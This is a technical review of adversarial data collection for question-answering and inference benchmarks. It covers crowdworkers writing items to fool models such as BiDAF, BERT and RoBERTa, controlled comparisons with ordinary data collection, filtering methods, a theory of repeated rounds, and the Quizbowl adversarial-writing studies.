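A test set written against a weak model becomes easier as models improve. Bartolo and colleagues point to RoBERTa's 73.2 F1 on the BiDAF set, not far below the human score of 78.5. In their results table, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets scores slightly higher, at 74.1. The table below compares those results with the scores that *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports for ELECTRA, another pretrained model, which was also trained on machine-written questions. All figures are test F1.

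| Test set written against | RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD only | RoBERTa, plus all adversarial sets | ELECTRA, plus machine-written questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 64.3 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 43.5 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 26.7 | 52.7 | 61.0 | 73.7 |

By 2021 the best model was less than two points behind people on the BiDAF set and almost 13 points behind on the RoBERTa set, so the test written against the stronger model stayed useful for longer. But much of the progress came from training on questions of the same kind, so the scores in the middle columns partly measure how well a model had learned this style.

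A model could exceed the human scores, which compare one randomly chosen non-expert's answers with the question writer's. Two people who both understand a passage may highlight different words. The scores may be slightly too high, though, because the team had already removed every question on which all three checkers disagreed with the question writer.

### Data from weak opponents was still useful for training

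An outdated test can still be good training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from one source at a time, then tested it on ordinary SQuAD questions and on questions that annotators wrote to fool RoBERTa.

| Source of the 10,000 training questions | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on the RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
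| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, improved it nearly as much as training it on questions written against RoBERTa itself, and lowered its performance on ordinary questions much less. For someone with a small budget and no other data, BiDAF, which was cheaper and easier to write questions against, would have been the better choice.

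Adding the full SQuAD training set eliminated the drop in SQuAD performance. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD whichever adversarial set it also trained on, compared with 86.3 when it trained on SQuAD alone. Training on the questions written against RoBERTa now had a clearer advantage on the hardest test, with an F1 of 45.9 compared with 42.4 for those written against BiDAF. Bartolo and colleagues think that a model trained only on the hardest questions may overfit to their peculiarities, and that ordinary questions counteract this.

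The benefit also depended on the model being trained. BERT and RoBERTa could learn something general from questions that were of little use to BiDAF. When BiDAF trained on the 10,000 questions written against it, its F1 on the matching test set was 11.6, lower than the 15.7 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. Its score on SQuAD itself fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

### What could carry over to today's models

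The fooling rates of 44% to 59% were measured on models that could only copy an answer from a passage, and the tricks that worked on them are mostly out of date. For example, a current model can identify Sting as a musician. The training results are also specific to their period, since they come from adding 10,000 examples to the training data of small models built for one task. They don't show that questions written against today's models would help much stronger successors, which learn from far more data and in different ways.

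*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, provides some evidence from a later generation. It includes tests on "Dynabench SQuAD". This is probably the same data, because the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, describes the first round of Dynabench question answering as identical to AdversarialQA. The Llama models did substantially worse on adversarial question answering than on ordinary SQuAD, both before and after the training that turned them into assistants. They showed no such gap on a set of adversarially built paraphrase pairs, so age had affected the two kinds of test differently.

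People scored only 74 to 79 F1 on these sets, so hard or ambiguous questions must explain part of the gap in question answering. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the Llama models read less well than people. Llama 3 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, which would very probably do better.

Ageing does not depend on how a model works, and Sung, Gor and colleagues still treat it as a general problem for adversarial datasets in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*. The lesson of the retraining test should also apply, although the experiment would be different now. Few authors can retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it the same question several times. Such models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that gives a wrong answer once may not give it again.

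The results about people are the most likely to last. Workers facing a stronger model wrote questions that other people also found harder. Their confirmed successes became rarer, while their unconfirmed ones continued at about the same rate.

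## Controlled comparisons with ordinary data collection

ANLI and "Beat the AI" compare adversaries of different strength, but neither had a control group of people writing the same kind of item at the same time with no model to beat. Bartolo and colleagues could compare their questions only with SQuAD, which other workers had written years earlier under different rules. To find out what a model in the loop adds, researchers have to remove it while keeping the writers, texts and pay as similar as possible. They also have to check separately whether the data improves a model on items it has not seen when used for training, and whether it measures and ranks models fairly when used as a test set.

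### A randomised trial

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers. They earned a base pay of $0.75 per passage. In the two adversarial groups, each question that fooled the model earned another $0.15, so fooling it with all five doubled the pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. It involved 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions, and each group produced about 50,000 questions.

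The design also separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The researchers built three training sets, each with as many questions about a passage as had fooled BERT on that passage. The first set contained the questions that fooled BERT. The second was a random draw from all the questions the BERT group had written about the same passages, including failed attempts. The third was a random draw from the questions written by the group with no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The researchers repeated this for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions per set.

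The table gives some results for RoBERTa after training on each of the BERT sets. The figures are exact-match percentages, averaged over ten training runs.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the BERT group | Trained on questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beat the AI", written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| "Beat the AI", written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
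| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA (quiz-show clues) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions gave better results on the first three tests, which people had also written against a model, but training on ordinary questions gave better results on the other four. Even on the three adversarial tests, ELECTRA did no better after training on questions written against ELECTRA than after training on ordinary ones.

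The harm was larger when the researchers trained BERT. On nine of twelve datasets from other projects, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on the ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

Much of that harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. On SQuAD, BERT scored 56.4% after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on randomly chosen adversarial ones and 42.6% after training on only the successful adversarial ones. Writing against a model therefore lowered the score by 4.5 points, and discarding the failed attempts lowered it by another 9.3. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of writing against a model explains their results better than success at fooling it.

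Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and faulty questions are more common among those that appear to fool the model. The questions that fooled BERT were also less varied. In samples of 1,130 questions, those written with no model included 148 beginning with "when" and 220 beginning with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things.

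Adding ordinary data reduced the damage but did not always remove it. BERT scored 11.3% on SearchQA when trained on only its original 23,100 ordinary questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the score to 8.7%, while adding the same number of new ordinary questions raised it to 13.6%.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round against fixed models. The benefit of dynamic collection could come later, when the model has learned from its first mistakes and writers have to find new ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this over 20 rounds.

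To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as the physics of sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements that either definitely followed from a paragraph or did not. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. The groups worked in parallel and each produced 550 statements a round. Nobody could join more than one group.

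Three people labelled each statement. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. This removed 30% of the statements written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one. Statements that had failed to fool the model stayed in the data.

The groups wrote quite different sentences. In the last round, one worker with no model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker facing the updated model fooled it with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts".

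For the test, three of the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten paragraphs, with no model in the loop. They dropped 21 that too few crowdworkers labelled correctly. Individual crowdworkers were 93.2% accurate on the rest.

Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off. By round 20, statements written against the updated model gave the best results. The best model trained on them reached 84.4% accuracy, and they led to 26% fewer errors than ordinary statements, which implies that training on ordinary statements gave about 79% accuracy. Statements written against the fixed model came in between. All three differences were statistically significant. Data quantity cannot explain the result, because annotators working without a model produced the most verified statements, 7,684 compared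 with 6,911 for the updated model.

A smaller advantage also appeared with ALBERT, a model that no worker had written against. ALBERT scored 69.1% before training on the new data. Afterwards it scored 83.1% with the ordinary statements, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the updated one.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied and difficult statements. Those written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary ones, and their grammar grew more complex from round to round. Their labels were also harder to predict without the paragraphs. A model given only the statements predicted 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the data written against the updated model.

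Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Ordinary writing would have been cheaper and better for a small project. In a large project, spending the same money on twice as many ordinary statements would probably not have closed the gap, because adding more of them had almost stopped helping.

### How both results can be right

Ordinary data gave better results than adversarial data both in the single round that Kaushik and colleagues ran and in the first four rounds of the longer study.

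The two studies differ most in how densely they covered their texts. The BERT training sets in the randomised trial had about three questions for each of 3,412 passages, while Wallace and colleagues collected roughly 700 statements about every paragraph. When a paragraph already has hundreds of statements, a writer with no model is likely to repeat earlier ones. Writing against an updated model discourages this because the model has been trained on those statements. With thousands of passages, the texts provide variety, so a model in the loop has less to add.

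The choice of test matters just as much. Kaushik and colleagues tested on datasets from other projects, with different texts and question styles, while Wallace and colleagues tested on the same ten paragraphs they had trained on, using statements that experts had designed to be challenging. On two outside datasets, MultiNLI and HANS (which targets known shortcuts in inference), Wallace and colleagues found that training on any of their three groups' data gave about the same accuracy, no better than before the training. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to fill tests with the phenomena that researchers already study. Such a test may favour training data with more complex sentences.

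The longer study also followed better practice than many adversarial projects, because it checked every statement and kept the failed attempts. The randomised trial suggests that discarding those attempts would have reduced the benefit.

Neither study tested whether many rounds of adversarial collection over a wide range of texts produce a model that does better on ordinary text from other sources. So far, the case for adversarial training data is good when the developer needs thorough coverage of a narrow domain and can pay for many rounds, and weak otherwise.

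### What the adversary does to a test set

The choice of adversary affects which models look good on a test set. Phang and Chen measured this with 18 pretrained models of 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They took four ordinary datasets, two for natural language inference and two for common-sense reasoning. They used each model in turn as the adversary to filter the test items, then scored all 18 on the items that remained.

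Their filter, AFLite, uses the adversary to turn every item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and deletes the items that most of them get right. It repeats this until few easy items are left. With most adversaries, the first pass deleted more than half of the test items.

Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, had filtered it. Guessing gives 33%. On the inference tests, the models' scores were then so close together that a few items could change a model's rank by several places. On the two common-sense tests, which had been harder to begin with, the stronger models stayed near the top, but their exact order still depended on the adversary.

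Filtering also favoured items whose labels annotators disagreed on. Five people had labelled each inference item, and they had agreed less on the items that survived stronger adversaries. Phang and Chen could not tell how many of these items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just hard. Using several adversaries together might make the rankings fairer but would not solve this problem, because every adversary they tried had the same effect.

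A 2022 summary by Phang and Chen also covers TextFooler, a program that replaces words in existing items until a model fails. They report that this method can also make tests harder and rankings unstable.

The evidence on live writing comes from ANLI and AdversarialQA, on which Phang and Chen tested models trained only on ordinary data. About half of the models did no better than chance on ANLI's first round, and only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance on the other two. The questions were therefore hard even for models that no worker had tried to fool. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in rounds 2 and 3, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, the stronger models still tended to score higher. These results are more encouraging than those for filtering, but only two of the 18 models had also served as adversaries, and neither was among the strongest.

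### Why a model that resembles the adversary loses

The penalty follows from how the test is built. In a hypothetical example, a pool of 1,000 sound items represents some task, and researchers keep only the 100 that model A gets wrong.

| Model | Failures in the full pool | Failures shared with A | Score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the adversary | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| A's close relative | 100 | 80 | 20% |
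| B, an unrelated model | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| C, a worse unrelated model | 150 | 30 | 70% |

The first three models are equally good at the task, and their scores differ only because they share different numbers of failures with A. Models built on the same pretrained network tend to fail on the same items, so the model that shares A's network does badly. If B had been the adversary, A would have scored 60% and B would have scored zero.

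With AFLite, Phang and Chen observed the effect directly by comparing each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered using that model. Nearly all the models fell, usually by several places, and none rose. Phang and Chen advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used as the adversary.

Model C shows the flaw that Bowman and Dahl pointed out, that a model can score higher than others by making different mistakes from the adversary. C fails on 50% more items than B, but most of these are items that A answered correctly and the researchers discarded. Developers could exploit this deliberately, and Bowman and Dahl imagine one who pretrains a model on none of the adversary's training data so that its unusual mistakes are less likely to match the adversary's.

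### Whether failures define an ability

Bowman and Dahl's broader objection rests on a distinction between a task, such as understanding paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the benchmark meant to measure it. A valid benchmark covers the full range of skills the task needs, and a clear gain on it should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. A collection of one model's failures doesn't necessarily meet either condition. They observe that any imperfect model could be given a test made up entirely of its own errors.

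Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary data collection. For instance, experts could add items to a crowdsourced set where they see gaps, or linguists could pay writers a bonus for avoiding overused words. Bowman and Dahl also want careful labeling, separate measures of social bias and enough items to detect real differences between models.

That last requirement is expensive. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even if workers took only a minute to write an item and 45 seconds to label one. This is a good practical argument for using a model in the loop, because if a model fails on 2% of ordinary items, the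 other 98% only confirm what was already known about its abilities.

The usual defence of adversarial sets is that they reveal weaknesses nobody had thought to test, and the randomised trial offers some support for this. In random samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written against BERT involved numbers, compared with seven of those written with no model. Training on the BERT group's questions also greatly improved RoBERTa's score on DROP, which tests numerical reasoning. The writers seem to have found a weakness that ordinary questions rarely tested. The numerical questions may not fully explain the improvement, though, because training on questions written against ELECTRA also raised the DROP score, by about seven points, and that set contained no more numerical questions than usual.

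Counting attempts to fool a model comes closer to showing how often a weakness matters than finding the weakness or scoring models on a set of failures, neither of which can establish it. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that how easily people fool a system indicates its quality better than static benchmarks do. Bowman and Dahl would accept adversarial contests that use a similar measure, comparing how hard it is to collect valid adversarial items for each of several systems. Each system then faces its own attackers, so none gains an advantage by making different mistakes from an earlier model that the items were collected against. They object much more strongly to freezing one system's failures and using them to rank other systems.

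### A theory of repeated rounds

If one round is not enough, the obvious remedy is to run more. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out mathematically how far this can go. They judge a benchmark by whether it leads to better models. Their basic model makes generous assumptions:

1. A perfect classifier exists. On whatever mixture of data they receive, developers can build a model with an error rate of at most ε.
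2. Annotators find all of the current model's failures, in the proportions in which they occur across the full range of cases.
3. The data for the next round is a mixture of the initial data and the failures of every model so far. In the simplest version, each part has equal weight.
4. The final system is a majority vote of all the models.

Real annotators and developers do worse than this, so any limit that holds under these assumptions is likely to be a real difficulty.

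If developers could reach zero error on their data, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would avoid every earlier mistake, so no two models would fail on the same case, and a majority vote of the three would always be right.

When ε is above zero, three rounds still help a great deal. If the initial data match the full range of cases, the first model fails on at most ε of them. Those failures make up half of the second model's data. The second model's error on all its data is at most ε, so its error on that half is at most 2ε. The first two models therefore fail together on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases.

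The third model's data has three equal parts, so its error on each part is at most 3ε. It and the first model both fail on at most 3ε² of cases. The second model may fail on up to 2ε of all cases, so it and the third both fail on at most 6ε². The vote is wrong only where at least two models fail. Including the overlap between the first two models, that is at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, the final error is at most 0.11%.

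Rounds after the third may not reduce the error. Each new set of failures makes every older part a smaller share of the mixture. With 20 equal parts and ε at 5%, a model could get one part completely wrong and still meet its target. It can therefore lose what earlier models had learned, which Shirali and colleagues describe as a form of catastrophic forgetting. They prove that for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, there are cases in which the final error is at least ε²/8. The error after three rounds was already of the order of ε², so more rounds cannot guarantee a lower order of error.

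The proof constructs a bad sequence of models but does not show that one will arise in every project. To see how common the problem might be, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They kept only items that a reference model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. A program stood in for the annotators by giving more weight to the items each new model missed. The average error of the vote levelled off above zero on both datasets, over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

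This is consistent with the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after round four. In the theory, annotators provide all of a model's failures at once, but each real round added at most 550 statements, so later rounds still supplied basic information about the paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues also trained one model on all the data rather than combining models by vote.

### Noise and a costlier design

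The theory predicts worse results when some labels are faulty. Suppose that 5% of all cases have random yes-or-no labels and that ε is 1%. Any model will be wrong on about half of the random cases, or 2.5% of the total, and on at most 1% of the total elsewhere, so at least 71% of its apparent failures are noise. If these failures make up half of the next round's data, noise rises from 5% of the data to about 38%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when the random share is larger than ε, noise makes up a substantial part of the data for a number of rounds that grows with the ratio of the random share to ε. Models trained on such data may do badly on the cases with reliable labels.

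As in the earlier arithmetic on ANLI, human checkers would remove some of this noise, but only where they can recognise it.

Static tests tolerate label noise much better than adversarial data collection does, probably because random errors in a static test lower every model's score by a similar amount, while an adversarial loop accumulates them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work by Hardt's group, describes a proof that noisy labels need not prevent a reliable ranking of models. When annotators are unreliable, the best use of a fixed budget is to label more items once each.

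Shirali and colleagues also found a design that can do better than the simple sequence. The organisers run three rounds and treat the majority vote of the resulting models as a single model. Annotators look for examples that this vote gets wrong, and the organisers add them to the initial data and run another three rounds. They repeat this once more, then take a majority vote of the three votes. The final error is of the order of ε³. With ε at 5%, ε² is 0.25% and ε³ is about 0.01%, although the bounds also include constants.

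This takes nine rounds of model building instead of three. The organisers cannot save time by running the three sequences side by side, because annotators might find the same failures in each. Adding another layer would take 27 rounds, more than the longest experiment had run. Shirali and colleagues doubt that deeper versions are practical. They also looked at letting the model grow more complex as it learns from new examples. This can reach zero error in theory, but it is too slow or needs too much computation.

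### Contamination, lifespan and the choice of design

A test also loses value through contamination, when models have seen its items in training. *Interactive Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on multi-turn tests, notes that static sets become more vulnerable as models and their training data grow. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) describes two common remedies: adding items from after a model's training period, or using rules, models or people to regenerate old items. Live writing also produces new items, but once published they are as exposed as any others. Filtering can remove items the adversary has memorised, but other models may have memorised the rest.

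Benchmark saturation has become routine. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) observes that people now create benchmarks for language models, and models solve them, "with clockwork regularity". Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests of the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast by a group that builds such tests, presents saturation as less alarming and discusses how AI can speed up building new ones.

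The Quanta article is about Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the theory. He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that the main scientific contribution of benchmarks is to rank models. In image recognition, rankings carried over from one dataset to another even when the scores did not. Language models are harder to compare because some have been trained on more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing it.

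If Hardt is right about rankings, adversarial test sets have a serious drawback, because the choice of adversary can change how models rank. He also warns that researchers are running out of ways to test models that outperform their human evaluators. This affects live writing more than most methods, because it needs people who can both find a failure and confirm it. Using models as judges is of limited help because, Hardt writes, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

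| | Static | Filtered | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Moderate to build and cheap to reuse, but very accurate models need far larger sets | Mostly computing, though the filter may discard over half of the source items | About twice as much per item in the study by Wallace and colleagues, and more as models improve |
| Coverage | Whatever writers think of, often with many easy and repetitive items | Loses skills the adversary already has | Can lose the same skills, but writers may add kinds of item that ordinary sets lack |
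| Validity | Good if the items represent the task and contain no clues to the answer | Doubtful, because disputed items become more common | Confirms real failures if the checking is good, but not how often they occur in ordinary use |
| Fairness of ranking | Fairly stable on a single task if models have had similar practice | Often unstable, and worst for the adversary and its relatives | Penalises the adversary, on evidence from few models |
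| Contamination | Grows after release | Carried over from the source set, except for what the adversary had memorised | Low when the items are new, then the same as for a static set |
| Lifespan | Ends when leading models saturate it | Depends on the strength of the adversary | Each round ages like a static set, and new rounds cost more |

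## Trick Me If You Can: showing quiz writers the model's evidence

The crowdworkers in ANLI and "Beat the AI" saw the model's prediction but no explanation for it. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues also showed writers which words had led the model to its answer and which earlier text it had matched. These writers came from the Quizbowl community and already knew how to make a question hard but fair.

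### Questions that players can interrupt

Quizbowl writers order their clues so that the player who knows most about a subject can answer first. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give the example of a question about Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Its first clue is that, at the premiere, the librettist played a character who asks for a glass of wine. It ends by asking for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Writers save "stock" clues, which are common in past questions or prominent on Wikipedia, for the end. A correct answer earns ten points, and interrupting with a wrong answer loses five.

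The first clue in a question may be the easiest for a computer, such as the aria "Un Bel Di" in a question about *Madama Butterfly*. The word "martensite" also gives the answer away, because it appears only in questions about steel. The first *Magic Flute* clue contains no names, so it is hard for a simple system as well.

### What the writers saw

A writer picked an answer from a fixed list and typed a question for it into a web page. According to the University of Maryland's *Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD* (2018), the list included only answers that had appeared at least three times in mainstream tournaments, so that computers would not fail just for lack of data.

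As the writer typed a question, the page showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that mattered most to its prediction. When the model was a retrieval system, the page also showed the matching text from past questions and Wikipedia. If the top guess was right, the page marked the point in the question where the model first answered correctly. The writer tried to make the model fail, or at least to delay its correct answer.

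One writer was working on a question about conic sections, the curves made by slicing a cone. The draft mentioned the hyperbola and said these shapes also include the ellipse and the parabola. The retrieval system answered correctly, and the page highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaced the phrase containing those words with a formula for the solid being sliced, one third of pi r squared times height, and the system changed its guess to "sphere". A person who remembers the formula for a cone's volume can still find the answer. But the edit also introduced a mistake, because the new text calls the result an area.

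In the Brahms question, the page highlighted "Ferdinand Pohl", and the writer then removed that name. Expert players could still answer the edited question easily, according to the University of Maryland's *Seeing How Computers “Think” Helps Humans Stump Machines*.

Writers were allowed to give up and submit a question that the model could answer. This weakens the selection effect seen in ANLI, where an item with a wrong answer key was more likely to be accepted. It also means there is no fooling rate to compare with the other projects' rates.

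### How people and machines did

The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against an RNN, a neural network that reads a text word by word. The first round used only the retrieval system, and in the second round writers could choose either model. The researchers trained both second-round models on about 110,000 past questions.

The experienced players who tested a sample of the questions answered the adversarial ones sooner than the ordinary ones. They interrupted with 41.6% of the question left, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The sample came from the first batch, so these results don't cover the questions written against the RNN.

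The researchers also tested a deep averaging network (DAN), a neural model that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order. Given the complete question, it answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly and 32.4% of those from the first round. All the models did badly on the opening clues of both kinds of question, and the difference between the two kinds appeared in the middle, where players usually interrupt.

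On ordinary questions, computers could already compete with strong human teams. A retrieval-based system from the Maryland group narrowly beat one such team, 260–215, in 2017. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that combined neural networks with retrieval. The system won a contest at NIPS, a machine learning conference, and beat six top quiz players 475–200. In June 2018 it played a comparable human team on 40 questions written to fool the Maryland retrieval system, and lost 300–30. Studio Ousia's system also used retrieval, so the writers had in effect been trying to fool part of it too.

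In December 2018, seven human teams, ranging from high-school players to national champions, played against computers on more than 400 questions written to fool the RNN. A few games were close, but the human teams won every match. The best computer entry, which was based on BERT, lost to a human team in the playoffs.

### Which questions fooled other models

The questions written against the retrieval system also lowered the accuracy of the RNN and the DAN in both rounds. In an early version of the study, with 651 questions, the two neural models lost more accuracy than the retrieval system, although the writers had never seen a neural model's output. Questions written against the RNN, however, were hard for the neural models but barely affected the retrieval system.

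Names may explain the difference. On average, 46% of the names in ordinary test questions also appeared in past questions with the same answer. The figure was 44% for questions written against the RNN and 35% for those written against the retrieval system. Removing a familiar name takes evidence away from any model that has learned to connect that name with the answer.

Changing the phrasing or adding a distraction may affect only the RNN. In a question about Tiananmen Square, the RNN recognised the clue "World Economic Herald" until the writer added another about "the history of shaving", a nickname for a poster of communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. Unfamiliar clues have little effect on retrieval systems. Questions written against the retrieval system, the simpler opponent, therefore made the more broadly useful test, much as questions written against BiDAF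 proved useful for training RoBERTa.

### Six kinds of difficulty

Wallace and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 questions by what made them difficult. Some questions belonged to more than one group.

| Kind of difficulty | Share | Example | Correct answer | A model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | A "self-inflicted method of death", where a past question had "taking of one's own life" | Suicide | Arthur Miller |
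| New clues | 26% | A critic's praise for a play that gets the price of a dozen eggs right | *The Little Foxes* | Not given |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | The man to whom the building at the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech is dedicated | Abraham Lincoln | Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Combining known clues | 15% | The man who died at the Battle of the Thames and whose brother was Tenskwatawa | Tecumseh | Battle of Tippecanoe |
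| Misleading answer type | 7% | A president who played the saxophone on television, introduced by a clue about a film appearance | Bill Clinton | Don Cheadle |
| Logic and calculation | 5% | The number of Spartans at Thermopylae plus 150 | 450 | Battle of Thermopylae |

In three of these examples, the model's answer matched the question's topic but was the wrong kind of answer. The model named a battle when one question asked for a man and another asked for a number, and it named a playwright when the third asked for a way of dying.

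New clues are weaker evidence because they mostly test whether a model has seen a particular fact. The early version of the study left them out of its analysis because they "trivially break systems". The later paper describes them as useful because they add variety and encourage developers to look beyond Wikipedia and past questions.

### Why matching text made good feedback

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, explain how this kind of retrieval system works. It finds the past question or Wikipedia page that best matches the new question, and gives that document's answer. It relies mainly on TF-IDF, which in its basic form adds up a score over the words that the question and the document share:

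score = sum of (times the word occurs in the document) × log(*N*/*n*)

Here *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. Suppose there are 100,000 documents and the logarithm is to base 10. A name found in ten documents adds 4 points each time it occurs, while a word found in 10,000 documents adds 1. Real systems also adjust for factors such as document length.

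Deleting the name removes its 4 points and leaves the other words' points unchanged. The highlighted words therefore helped cause the answer, and writers could roughly predict what an edit would do, though they could not easily predict which document would then rank first.

For the RNN, the page estimated how much removing a single word would lower the model's confidence in its answer. Such estimates can mislead, as Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the word that seemed least important to a neural model. One model had correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage. It gave the same answer when only the word "did" was left of the question, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. In another question, removing one minor word moved "advertisement" from the most important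 word to the least important.

One writer, working on a question about the politician Huey Long, kept replacing words that the page highlighted. For instance, they described Charles Coughlin as a Catholic priest and radio host instead of naming him. The neural model still answered correctly, so the writer gave up and submitted the question.

Wallace and colleagues had no control group of writers who saw only the verdict, so their study can't show how much the evidence helped. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) included one. Crowdworkers edited hotel reviews to make a model less confident about whether each review was fake. When the model was a simple one that adds up a weight for each word, people who saw the weights lowered its confidence more than people who didn't. With BERT, common ways of highlighting the important words in each review made no difference,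 but seeing the word weights of a simple model trained to imitate BERT did help. An explanation can therefore help even when it doesn't describe the real cause of an answer, as long as people can use it to predict how the model will react to edits.

The user's expertise matters too. Feng and Boyd-Graber had 30 Quizbowl players and 30 novices answer questions with a retrieval system's help. Highlighted words helped the experts most, and adding the matching text helped them further. The novices trusted the system too much and often answered too early. Quizbowl writers were probably better placed than ordinary crowdworkers to use such a display.

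In interviews, several writers said the display was most useful for exposing stock clues. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a common clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model used it to answer. The display therefore also helped them write better questions for people. Sung and colleagues kept the retrieval panels for a 2023 competition against language models, but asked for simpler questions.

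### Fool Me Twice

Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Twice*, gave writers similar feedback in a game where the opponents were other people. The players, who were Google employees, took turns as authors and voters:

1. The author receives a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim about it and marks one or two passages that settle the matter.
2. As the author types, a TF-IDF system shows the passages it would retrieve and highlights the matching words. The author tries to keep the marked passages away from the top of the list.
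3. A voter sees one true and one false claim by other players and has to pick the false one before time runs out.
4. The voter can ask for passages that the retrieval system has found, each of which costs 30 seconds.
5. A voter who is right keeps up to 120 points, one for each second left, and the rest go to the authors. If the voter is wrong, nobody gets any of these points.

For example, a voter who answers correctly after 20 seconds of thought and two passages keeps 40 points and leaves 80 to the authors. The authors score highest when a claim is hard but possible to judge. A claim with a wrong answer key tends to earn nothing, because voters who reason correctly are marked wrong. In ANLI, such an item counted as a success until the checkers caught it.

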